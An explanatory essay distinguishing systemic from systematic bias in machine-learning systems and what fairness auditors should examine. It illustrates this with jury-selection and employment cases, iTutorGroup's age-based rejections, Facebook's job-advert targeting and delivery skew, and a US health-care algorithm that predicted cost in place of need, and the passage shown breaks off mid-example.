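# Systemic versus systematic bias in machine learning, and where fairness audits should look

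## What systemic and systematic bias mean, and how a fairness audit works

Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and governments use machine-learning systems to help make decisions about people, and some of those systems treat one group worse than another without good reason. A fairness audit examines whether a system does this and why. The cause is usually harder to establish than the unfair treatment itself. If an auditor finds that a lender's software turns down more Black applicants than white ones, the cause may lie in any of several places, including the software, the data behind it, the managers who ordered it, or the institution that collected the data twenty years earlier.

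Some writers distinguish systemic bias, which arises from the "interworkings of the system", from systematic bias, which comes from a "concerted effort to favor certain outcomes". Systemic bias in this sense is an unintended result of the way an institution ordinarily runs. If this distinction holds up, an auditor who can tell which kind is present knows to examine the institution's routines if the bias is systemic, and to look for whoever planned it if the bias is systematic.

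### Where the distinction comes from

An online encyclopedia entry distinguishes systemic from systematic bias, with a "citation needed" tag after an example that classes affirmative action as systematic, and racism and caste as systemic. The example is questionable because American legislatures wrote a good deal of racial segregation into statute, a concerted effort that seems systematic too.

The passage also conflates two distinctions. One is between planned and unplanned bias, and the other is between bias that comes from the character of a whole system and bias that comes from an individual flaw. Neither distinction determines the other. A government can plan a bias that runs through an entire system, as South Africa's did under apartheid. An individual flaw can be unplanned, as when a clerk loads last year's file and the software skips everyone who has moved house since. "Systemic"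 and "systematic" describe at most two of the four combinations, and apartheid could fairly be called both.

Even the word "planned" is ambiguous, because an organization can plan a rule without intending its effect. For example, a lender can deliberately require applicants to have lived at one address for five years without considering how this would affect recent immigrants.

Ordinary English only weakly supports the distinction. According to the entry *systematic / systemic* in Common Errors in English Usage (2016), "systematic" describes things people do by an organised method, such as sorting socks into piles. But the word can also describe anything so consistent that there might as well be a system behind it, such as a man's habit of always leaving the toilet seat up, which involves no concerted effort. "Systemic" is a rarer technical word for what happens to or inside a system. A systemic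 disease affects many parts of the body, and a systemic weedkiller sprayed on the leaves travels down to the roots. This sense concerns how far something spreads, whether or not anyone intended it to, as they did with the weedkiller.

An important source for the idea that institutions do harm without an obvious wrongdoer is *Black Power* (Ture and Hamilton, 1967), which distinguished individual racism from institutional racism. Kwame Ture, then still called Stokely Carmichael, was a civil rights organiser, and Charles V. Hamilton was a political scientist. They took both of their main examples from Birmingham, Alabama. The bombing of a Black church there by white terrorists was an act of individual racism that most of society deplored. Five hundred Black babies also died in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical facilities. Ture and Hamilton attributed those deaths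 to institutional racism, which works through "established and respected forces in the society" and is much harder to blame on particular people.

Ture and Hamilton defined racism in general as basing decisions and policies on race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group", and they held that institutional racism depends on anti-Black attitudes throughout society. Their account didn't require a single visible culprit, but it still involved purpose. Later writers dropped that requirement too. The resulting idea can more plainly be called unplanned institutional bias, meaning disadvantage that an institution's ordinary rules and routines produce without anyone aiming at it. Its supposed opposite is deliberate skew, which is bias that someone puts into a system to favour or disfavour certain outcomes.

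### Statisticians and lawyers use the words differently

A statistician who calls an error systematic means only that it isn't random. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that a random error may distort a result on any one occasion but balances out on average. A systematic error does not balance out. One can write any recorded value as a sum:

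recorded value = true value + b + e

Here e is random noise that averages zero, and b is a constant. Averaging n independent records shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n, so ten thousand records reduce it to about a hundredth of its original size. The constant b doesn't shrink. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy, the average of ten thousand weighings will still be two kilograms too high.

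For fairness, b is worrying when it differs between groups. If a spoken-language test marks down one accent by five points on average, testing more people measures the gap more precisely but does not reduce it. The value of b also doesn't show what caused it, since a sloppy procedure and a malicious one can both lower a speaker's score by five points. Systematic error, in this sense, includes both unplanned institutional bias and deliberate skew.

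Jury law comes closer to reversing the popular meaning, because lawyers there use "systematic" for roughly what the popular distinction calls systemic. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duren v. Missouri* (1979) concerned a state rule that excused any woman from jury service if she asked. In Jackson County, women made up 54% of adults but only 14.5% of the people in the weekly jury pools. The defendant had to show "systematic exclusion", which the Court explained as exclusion inherent in the selection process. Chernoff (2014) points out that a defendant who relies on the Sixth Amendment's guarantee of a representative jury pool need not allege that any official discriminated. For an initial case, it is enough that the process itself produces the shortfall, "whether by accident or design". Chernoff argues that many courts wrongly demand proof of discriminatory intent, which belongs to a different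 constitutional claim.

In US employment law, "systemic" can refer to intentional discrimination. The law recognises two basic forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and proof of motive is critical to it. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule falls disproportionately on a protected group and the employer cannot justify it by business necessity. It requires no proof of motive. *Theorizing Systemic Disparate Treatment Law* (Selmi, 2011) uses "systemic" for large-scale claims of intentional discrimination, known in the statute as "pattern or practice" claims, rather than for disparate impact. Morrison's *Duke-ing Out Pattern or Practice After Wal-Mart* also uses "systemic claim" as another name for these claims.

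The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), involved plainly deliberate conduct. The government accused a nationwide trucking company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of long-distance driving, which paid better than the jobs it gave them. In March 1971 the company had 1,828 long-distance drivers. Five had Spanish surnames and eight were Black, and the company had hired all the Black drivers after the government first sued. In Atlanta, where just over half of residents were Black, all 57 long-distance drivers were white. Witnesses described more than forty specific incidents of discrimination. One witness, George Taylor, a city driver in Los Angeles, had asked his terminal manager about moving to long-distance work, and the manager answered, "I don't feel that the company is ready for this right now."

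The government had to prove that discrimination was the company's standard operating procedure, rather than just isolated or accidental acts, and it succeeded. The Court called this discrimination "systematic and purposeful," so "systemic" and "systematic" have both come to describe the same conduct.

The case also contained something much closer to unplanned institutional bias. Under the union contract, a city driver who moved to long-distance work gave up the seniority that counted for choosing jobs and surviving layoffs, and started again at the bottom. The rule applied to every race, and the Court accepted that the company and the union had negotiated it without any discriminatory purpose. It still locked in the results of the earlier exclusion. The Court let the rule stand, because Congress had protected seniority systems of that kind. Here, then, were two sources of disadvantage for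 the same workers at the same company, and the one that lawyers now call systemic is the one the company intended. (Economists have a formal definition of systemic discrimination too, which does not turn on intent.)

### Sorting bias by where it comes from

Guidance on AI uses "systemic" in its sociological sense. Schwartz and colleagues sort AI bias into three categories. Systemic bias results from institutional procedures and practices that leave some social groups better off and others worse off. It can occur without conscious prejudice when the majority follows existing rules or norms. Institutional racism and sexism are the usual examples, but the category also includes everyday infrastructure designed without disabled people in mind. Statistical and computational bias stems from errors that arise when a sample doesn't represent the population. Schwartz and colleagues list wrong data,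 over-simple models and the treatment of outliers among the causes. Human bias consists of systematic, often unconscious errors in thinking that come from mental shortcuts. One example is anchoring, which means sticking too closely to the first number one hears.

The definitions of statistical bias and human bias both use "systematic" in its statistical sense, so in this scheme it can't be the opposite of "systemic".

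Schwartz and colleagues give deliberate bias no category of its own, although they write twice that bias can enter an AI system "purposefully or inadvertently". They also mention purposeful bias that helps users, as when a shopping site models its customers' leanings to show them things they will like. The closest match to deliberate bias in their glossary is probably funding bias, where someone reports skewed results to satisfy a sponsor, and they class that as human bias. They say the list is not exhaustive. However, an auditor using it would find categories for a badly drawn sample and for an employee who trusts the software too much, but no obvious category for an engineer who wrote a rule to keep a group out.

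An older scheme has the same gap, though it is more useful for finding faults. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into preexisting, technical and emergent bias. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. An online form that accepts only the Latin alphabet has a technical bias against people whose names are written in another one. A reading app that suits the adults it was designed for has an emergent bias if it is later given to schoolchildren and does not suit them.

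Preexisting bias overlaps heavily with NIST's systemic category, and technical bias with its statistical and computational one. Emergent bias, a main category in the 1996 scheme, is one of dozens of glossary entries in the NIST guide. That looks like a loss for auditors, because the 1996 categories give them a rough idea of whether a fault arose in society before the system existed, in the engineering, or after release. Neither scheme sorts by intent, so deliberate skew could fall under almost any category in either.

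### How a model learns from labels and inputs

Faults can enter a model when engineers train it. Suppose a bank wants a model to score loan applications. It gathers records of past customers. Each record holds inputs, the facts the model uses to make its prediction, such as income, years in the current job and postcode. It also holds a label, the recorded outcome the model is supposed to predict, which here is whether the customer repaid.

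A simple model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The training program scores a past customer, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the records, the weights stop changing much, and the bank uses them to score new applicants. Language models, which produce text, have many more weights and a more complicated formula, but their initial training works in much the same way, with the next word in a text as the label.

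Training treats the label as the right answer, without testing whether it is true or fair. Suppose the bank has poor repayment data and instead uses whether a loan officer approved the application as the label. The model now learns to imitate loan officers. If they were harsher on Black applicants, the model will tend to be harsher too, even if no one who built it wanted that. The officers' decisions are examples of upstream decisions, which are earlier decisions, often made by another institution, that shaped the data a system now uses.

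Repayment is a better label, but the bank knows only whether the people it lent to repaid. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular earlier decision. If officers once turned down nearly everyone from one district, the records contain almost no repayments from there, and the model has little evidence to correct the officers' view.

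A model can still be racially biased after race is deleted from its inputs, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for something else. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, for example, a postcode can stand in for race. Labels can also be proxies, when what an institution cares about is hard to measure and it records something easier instead.

Here the distinction between planned and unplanned bias becomes less clear. A loan officer in 1995 may have rejected applicants out of open prejudice, while the data scientist who reused those decisions in 2020 may not have intended to discriminate or known about the officer's prejudice. Whether the resulting bias is deliberate depends on whose decision is being considered, so an auditor may not find a single answer for the whole system.

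### Four kinds of evidence

Audits vary in form and quality, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge, and there is no standard way to do one. Still, most of the evidence falls into four kinds, each of which leaves something out.

An outcome comparison looks at how decisions or errors differ between groups, in real or test data. As a rule of thumb for hiring, US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a lender approves 50% of its white applicants and 30% of its Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which would be a warning by that rule.

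Chance can also produce gaps, so courts ask how unlikely a gap would be by chance alone. Selmi describes the usual threshold as two standard deviations. Suppose a quarter of qualified applicants are Black and a firm hires 200 people. One would expect about 50 Black hires, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or roughly 6. If only 35 of the hires were Black, the shortfall would be about two and a half standard deviations, which is past the threshold, and chance would be a poor explanation.

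An auditor who repeats the comparison at each stage of a process can sometimes find the stage where the fault lies. The defendant in *Duren* did this. Officials began by sending questionnaires to people they picked at random from the voter list, and nothing suggested a shortage of women at that stage. Women made up 26.7% of the people later summoned, and 14.5% of those in the jury pools. This suggested that the fault lay in the two steps where women could opt out, one before the summons and one after it. At the second step, officials also treated a woman who didn't turn up as having opted out.

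Group averages can also hide harm to individuals. Schwartz and colleagues warn that a test may screen out a disabled applicant because of the disability, even when disabled people as a group score as well as everyone else.

In a paired test, an auditor changes only the group signal and compares the decisions. For example, the auditor might submit the same loan application twice, once under a typically white name and once under a typically Black one. If the decisions differ consistently, the name caused the difference. The test cannot detect bias that works through something the auditor holds constant, such as the postcode, because it is the same on both applications.

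Auditors can also inspect the model itself. They read the code, the list of inputs and, if the model is simple enough, the weights. For a language model, they read the operator's written instructions. An auditor might find that a scoring formula subtracts forty points from applicants in one postcode. This locates the fault precisely, but it doesn't show whether a person typed in the penalty or the training program derived it from old data.

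An auditor's most direct evidence of intent is decision records, which show who chose a rule, label, variable or data source, and why. For example, a memo might show that a manager picked "approved by a loan officer" as the label because repayment data would take five years to collect. Such records often don't exist, but Schwartz and colleagues note that missing documentation may indicate that developers skipped the organisation's own procedures.

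Without records, people sometimes infer intent from numbers. In Selmi's account of the reasoning behind the trucking case, courts assume that employers act purposefully and know who works for them. If statistics rule out chance and the employer offers no other plausible explanation, courts infer intentional discrimination. That was a safe inference about a trucking company in the early 1970s, when many employers had openly discriminated only a few years before. Selmi doubts that statistics alone are still such strong evidence and wants plaintiffs to explain what produced the pattern. The inference seems weaker still for trained models, because a model can reproduce a pattern from old records that its owner has never examined.

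### Questions for any case

We can ask five questions about any deployed system. What did someone plan? What effect, if any, did they intend? Where was the fault? What evidence revealed it? Would an auditor guided by the word "systemic" or "systematic" have looked in the right place?

A Connecticut jury case is a useful first example, although its software did not use machine learning. *United States v. Jackman* (1995), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes a court's jury pool that included nobody from the cities of Hartford and New Britain. As a result, the Black and Hispanic share of the pool was well below those groups' share of the voting-age population. Comparing outcomes was enough to show this disparity, and an earlier ruling had dealt with the exclusion before anyone could explain it. Hartford's absence was later traced to a programming error that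 made the computer read the "d" in "Hartford" to mean that every potential juror in the city was deceased, so none of them received a questionnaire.

Nobody intended that, and the fault lay in how a program read one letter. The comparison revealed the gap, but explaining it required knowledge of the program. The legal term for the result was "systematic exclusion", and an auditor who took "systematic" in its popular sense would have looked for a plot. An auditor told that the bias was "systemic" would have looked at the customs of the jury office, which is closer to the cause but still wrong. The names of New Britain's residents had never gone into the computer, and by 1995 nobody had explained why.

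## Job adverts and hiring software: exclusion by written rule and by optimisation

The exclusion of Hartford's residents from the jury pool was unintentional, but a programmer can exclude people just as completely on purpose, with about as little code. The clearest hiring case involves iTutorGroup, the brand name of three companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China.

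### An age limit in the application software

In May 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, sued the three companies. The EEOC (2022) alleged that in 2020 they programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. In its complaint, quoted by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the EEOC alleged that the program "intentionally discriminated against older applicants".

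A rejected applicant exposed the rule. According to the trade publication HR Dive's summary of the complaint, she applied with her real birth date and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. This paired test with a sample of one would be weak evidence against a human recruiter, whose judgement might vary from day to day. It is much stronger evidence against software, because a program that compares a date with a threshold gives the same answer every time.

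One pair of applications could not show where the cut-offs lay or how many other people they excluded. That requires the application records or the code. The exact cut-offs are still slightly unclear. The EEOC described them as 55 "or older" and 60 "or older", but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.* (2023), the consent decree that settled the case, gives the allegation as "over" 55 and "over" 60. A woman of exactly 55 would be rejected under the first version but not the second. The code would show which is right, but the case ended too early for that. According to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the two sides planned to gather evidence first on whether tutors were employees and then on the rejected applicants, and they settled before the second stage.

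The companies denied all the allegations, and the decree is not an admission. They agreed to pay $365,000, half as back pay and half as damages, to applicants allegedly rejected in March and April 2020. If all 200 or more applicants claimed a share, the average would be at most $1,825. The EEOC (2023) noted that the companies had by then stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If they start again, they must invite the rejected applicants to reapply, interview those who do, and train everyone involved in hiring. They may not ask for a birth date before making a job offer, but they may ask whether an applicant is over 18. The decree lasts five years, or until three years after hiring resumes if that is later.

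The ban on birth dates is a sensible remedy here, since a program can't apply an age limit without knowing the applicant's age. It would do less against a trained model, which might pick up age from a graduation year, but nobody alleged that iTutorGroup used one. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the EEOC's complaint alleged only that the system asked for dates of birth and rejected people past the cut-offs, though many news reports called this an AI case. There was no label, training data or earlier institution's decision to trace. Applicant-screening systems of the kind at issue in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, and the language models that now rank applicants, may contain no written age rule for an auditor to find.

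If the allegation is true, whoever put the age limits into the hiring software meant to reject people past those ages. Why they chose those limits is less clear. The two cut-offs match China's statutory retirement ages at the time for men and for women in white-collar posts, so the rule's writer may simply have copied a convention from home. That is a guess, and it wouldn't excuse the rule, since disparate treatment doesn't require hostility. But it suggests that even a hard-coded exclusion can come from routine practice.

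### Facebook's menu of exclusions

An employer can also exclude people before they apply, by never showing them the advert. For several years, Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by age, sex, location, interests and "ethnic affinity", a category it assigned to users based on the pages and posts they engaged with. This was a proxy for race, since Facebook didn't ask users their race. Advertisers could include or exclude an affinity group.

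In October 2016 Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr. of the news organisation ProPublica tested Facebook's advert-targeting menu for their article *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. They bought an advert in the housing category, aimed it at people looking for a house, and excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The company promised to stop such exclusions in housing, employment and credit adverts. A year later ProPublica bought dozens of rental adverts that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved every one.

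Employers could also target job adverts by age and sex. In December 2017 ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported that dozens of large employers, including Verizon and Amazon, had limited job adverts on Facebook to younger users. The reporters relied partly on Facebook's notices telling users why they were seeing an advert, which stated the age range the employer had picked. In 2018 the ACLU (a civil liberties organisation), a trade union and individual workers challenged employers that had aimed job adverts at men, and Facebook for making it possible.

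Responsibility was split here, unlike at iTutorGroup. Facebook designed the menu, and it told ProPublica that advertisers needed to include and exclude groups to test how their marketing performed. An employer that ticked "men" deliberately kept women from seeing the job, using a tool that Facebook had built for general marketing. An auditor would have found that exclusion recorded in the employer's settings but not in Facebook's code, which contained only the menu.

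In March 2019 Facebook settled several of these disputes with civil rights groups, the union and others. It agreed to pay just under $5 million and to stop advertisers in the United States from targeting housing, employment and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. It later extended similar restrictions to other countries. These restrictions addressed only the part of the problem that came from employers' choices.

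### How a neutral advert reaches an uneven audience

The advertiser's choice of audience only determines who is eligible to see an advert. The platform then decides which of those people see it. *Automated discrimination*, AlgorithmWatch's account of an experiment by a Berlin research group, describes this as a second round of targeting that happens without the advertiser's knowledge.

It works through an auction. Each time a user opens Facebook and there is space for an advert, the system compares all the adverts for which that user is eligible. Facebook has described the score roughly like this:

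total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a response, such as a click. The predicted chance comes from a model that Facebook trains on users' past behaviour. Facebook shows the advert with the highest total value.

Suppose a garage offers $1 per click for an advert seeking a mechanic, and makes every adult in the city eligible to see it. Men have clicked on similar adverts more often, so the model predicts a 2% chance of a click from a typical man and 1% from a typical woman. Leaving out the quality score, the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best competing advert is worth 1.5 cents for every user, the garage wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. A twofold difference in predicted clicks has then excluded women entirely. In practice, competition varies from user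 to user, so the usual result is an audience skewed towards men rather than a completely male one.

The skew can also reinforce itself. The system records clicks only from people who saw the advert, so the clicks are selective labels, like loan repayments, which banks observe only for people they lend to. Women who never see the advert for the mechanic's job can't click on it, so their clicks can't correct the model if it underestimated their interest.

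Price can produce a skew even when predicted interest is the same for everyone. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance of a click from every user, so the garage's advert is always worth 2 cents. Shops compete hard for women's attention, so the best rival advert is worth 2.5 cents when the user is a woman and 1.5 cents when the user is a man. The garage again reaches only men, because companies selling other things have priced it out of reaching women. Neither the garage nor the model has treated women differently.

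These two routes need different fixes. A less stereotyped prediction model would help only with the first. An employer could counter the second by running a separate campaign for women with a higher bid, but the ban on targeting job adverts by sex also forbids this.

### What live adverts revealed

The best-known evidence on price is *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker. They ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries promoting careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and made men and women equally eligible to see it. Over 20% more men than women saw it, so women were about 45% of the audience. Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women was a poor explanation for the gap. The gap also did not follow how countries treated women in work or education. Price was consistent with the results.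 Advertisers pay more to reach women, particularly younger ones, so a system that optimises for cheap clicks shows the advert to more men.

Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski, Miranda Bogen and colleagues found much larger skews the same year, in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They ran adverts at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience, and changed only the content. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached an audience 75% Black. Facebook reported the sex of an advert's audience but not its race, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, and arranged them so that the region where someone saw the advert indicated that person's race.

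Two further tests by Ali and colleagues helped to locate the cause. When they varied the budget for the same advert, the audience was more than 55% male on very small budgets and more than 55% female on large ones, as one would expect if women cost more to reach and small budgets buy the cheapest views. They also made the pictures in some adverts almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered these adverts about as unevenly as the visible versions. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and predicting who would respond.

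AlgorithmWatch found the same kind of skew in Germany in 2020. On Facebook, its advert for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women, while its simultaneous advert for childcare workers reached 258 men and 6,456 women. The higher price of reaching women can't explain the second result, because it pushes every advert towards men. Prediction is the more likely explanation for skews of this size.

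All these comparisons are open to the reasonable objection that the jobs require different qualifications. If more men than women are qualified for lumber work, a system that finds qualified people will find more men. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann, 2021) avoided this problem by pairing real jobs that needed similar qualifications but were at employers with different workforces. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where nearly all drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and salespeople for cars and for jewellery. The two adverts in each pair ran at the same time, so prices were the same for both.

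In all three pairs, Facebook showed the job with the more male workforce to a more male audience. Neither qualifications nor price could account for the difference, so the remaining explanation is Facebook's prediction of who would be interested. The same test on LinkedIn found no significant difference. The test compares the two adverts in each pair, so it can't detect a skew that affects both equally. But the LinkedIn result does show that a platform can deliver job adverts without copying the existing workforce in the way Facebook's system did.

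In all four studies, someone reviewing the advertiser's choices would have found nothing wrong, since the researchers had made men and women equally eligible. Sending the same application twice, as in the test that exposed iTutorGroup, would not reveal the problem either, because women who never see an advert don't apply. Even the employer's hiring figures can look fair. If an advert reaches 960 men and 40 women, and 5% of each apply, the employer gets applications from 48 men and 2 women. If it then hires half of each group, the selection rates are identical and the hiring passes the four-fifths rule, although 24 of the 25 people hired are men.

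To find the skew, an auditor has to look at who saw the advert, either by buying adverts or by getting the platform's delivery data. Real Women in Trucking, a drivers' organisation, took the second approach in a complaint to the EEOC in December 2022. Its lawyers at Gupta Wessler used data from Meta, Facebook's parent company, on real job adverts that employers had placed on Facebook, and blamed the delivery algorithm. The covering letter (Real Women in Trucking, 2022) describes a "pattern or practice" charge about "systemic gender and age discrimination". Lawyers use those terms for deliberate exclusion like the trucking company's, so an auditor could not have known from the wording to examine the advert auction.

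### The Dutch and French decisions

The campaign group Global Witness repeated these experiments in the United Kingdom in 2021. Facebook showed its advert for mechanics to an audience that was 96% male and its advert for nursery nurses to one that was 95% female. A Facebook spokesperson said the system tries to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in". That is a fair description of the mechanism, but a job seeker could object to the system using a prediction of their interest to decide which jobs they see.

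Global Witness then turned to countries where it could bring formal complaints. In early 2023 it ran job adverts in France and the Netherlands, each for two days, according to reporting republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. It and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that 97% of the people who saw adverts for receptionists were women, and 96% of those who saw adverts for mechanics were men. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, on average across several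 countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women made up 78.6% for stereotypically female ones.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had engaged in indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The reasoning depended on the burden of proof. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the experiments were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut and failed to. Global Witness did not need access to the algorithm or proof that anyone at Meta intended to exclude women from jobs in garages.

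The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor how much stereotyping its algorithm produces and to take steps to neutralise it. Carlotta Dotto reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the ruling isn't legally binding, although a court that later heard the case would have to consider it.

France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, a Reuters report, says the Defender found indirect sex discrimination, recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta rejected the ruling in early November.

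"Indirect" is a slightly odd label for the discrimination these bodies described. An indirectly discriminatory practice is supposed to be neutral on its face, like a minimum height for police officers. But Meta acknowledged to the Dutch Institute that its algorithm can use a user's gender as a data point, and in the French case, according to the same Reuters report, the Defender found that the system treats users differently because of their gender. A human recruiter who gave job leaflets mainly to men, because men usually took them, would probably be accused of direct discrimination. The recruiter would know what he was doing, though, while the delivery system applies weights that a training program adjusted to predict clicks. Under European law, these bodies can find discrimination without deciding whether it is direct or indirect.

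### Masked bias, and bias that a company knows about

The experiments show that Facebook's delivery was skewed and partly show how, but they can't show that nobody intended it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an influential law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, argues more generally that a prejudiced decision maker can deliberately produce any discrimination that data mining can produce by accident, while the system appears neutral. They called this "masking". Deliberate and accidental discrimination can produce the same outcome data, so comparing outcomes won't distinguish them, however large the sample.

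Inspecting the model may not separate deliberate from accidental discrimination either, since a proxy looks the same whatever the engineer's motive. That leaves decision records, internal messages and testimony as evidence of intent. Barocas and Selbst were mainly concerned with unintended discrimination, and that seems the right presumption for Facebook's ad delivery. The company uses click prediction to make money on every kind of advert, so an accidental explanation is sufficient. The iTutorGroup rule was unusual because it was crude enough for a single changed birth date to expose it.

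What happened later is harder to describe as an accident. After Ali and colleagues published their results in 2019, Facebook said it had been examining its delivery system and was exploring changes. That year the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused the company of discriminating through delivery as well as targeting. In June 2022 Meta settled the resulting case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a correction for housing adverts. The system, introduced in 2023, compares the people who have seen an advert with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to bring the two groups closer together. Meta then extended it to job and credit adverts in the United States.

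Meanwhile the Dutch mechanic adverts were still reaching an audience that was 96% male. Dotto quotes Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness, who called it "outrageous" that Meta had not made the same changes everywhere. Meta declined to comment on the Dutch ruling. In 2023 it had pointed to its ban on targeting job adverts by gender and said it was working with academics and human rights groups on algorithmic fairness. The ban applies to advertisers' choices, and nobody had alleged that those were at fault.

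It's hard to say whether a skew like this is deliberate. Meta optimises for responses, and would presumably be just as happy for men and women to see the mechanic's job equally often if revenue stayed the same. On that view the skew isn't deliberate, because nobody introduced it to disadvantage women. But "unplanned" is too generous once a company has heard about the effect, built a correction and used it in only one country, because by then somebody has either decided against using it elsewhere or let the question drop.

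There may be respectable reasons for the delay. Correcting delivery probably reduces clicks somewhat, so employers pay more for each one. The platform also has to use people's sex to balance the audience, which raises privacy questions in Europe that the parties to an American settlement did not have to answer. A company might also think it should change a product only where the law clearly requires it. But these are reasons for tolerating a known effect, and an auditor can ask for them, test them and establish when the company adopted them. Nobody could have done that in 2015, when there may have been no decision about gender skew to find.

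So an auditor of a system like this needs to know when the operator first learned of the skew, who had the authority to change the system, and what they did next. Records of this are more likely to exist than a written admission of prejudice, because complaints and settlements generate paperwork. Under the Dutch Institute's duty to monitor, ignorance is itself a failing, so a company can't avoid the question of what it knew by declining to measure.

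Calling the iTutorGroup rule "systematic", in the popular sense, would have helped an auditor by prompting a search for an instruction and its author. The birth-date test suggests there was an instruction to find. Calling Facebook's advert delivery "systemic" correctly directs attention to the ordinary business of predicting clicks and selling attention. But it also implies that there is nobody in particular to question, even though by 2023 people at Meta had already built the correction for American adverts.

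## A health programme that predicted cost in place of need

Facebook wanted to predict whether someone would click, and its delivery model did that. American health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, but the software they used predicted how much each patient would cost. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

### Comparing patients with the same score

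High-risk care management programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra primary care appointments and more time with dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year in the United States. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of the most widely used tools. Working with a large academic hospital, they had access to the scores, the inputs, the label, and the patients' later medical and billing records, which outside auditors seldom get.

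The sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the results. The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which list age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically referred anyone who scored above the 97th percentile to the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

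If the score measured need equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score would be equally ill on average. In symbols:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here R is the score, H is the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict, and E means the average. The researchers' main measure of H was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or high blood pressure.

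At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements are useful confirmation because a count of diagnoses depends on what doctors write down, although a laboratory result is also missing if nobody orders the test.

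### Accurate about cost and wrong about need

The software's label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The software predicted this well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual spending would have passed the software.

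The problem was that Black patients cost less than white patients who were similarly ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year, and it was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues held the particular illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

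Suppose Alice and Beth each have four chronic conditions of the same severity. Alice lives near a hospital and sees specialists regularly, so her insurer spends $3,000 a year on each condition. Beth has no car and can't easily leave work, so she misses appointments, and her insurer spends $2,000 on each. If nothing changes next year, their costs will be:

Alice: 4 × $3,000 = $12,000

Beth: 4 × $2,000 = $8,000

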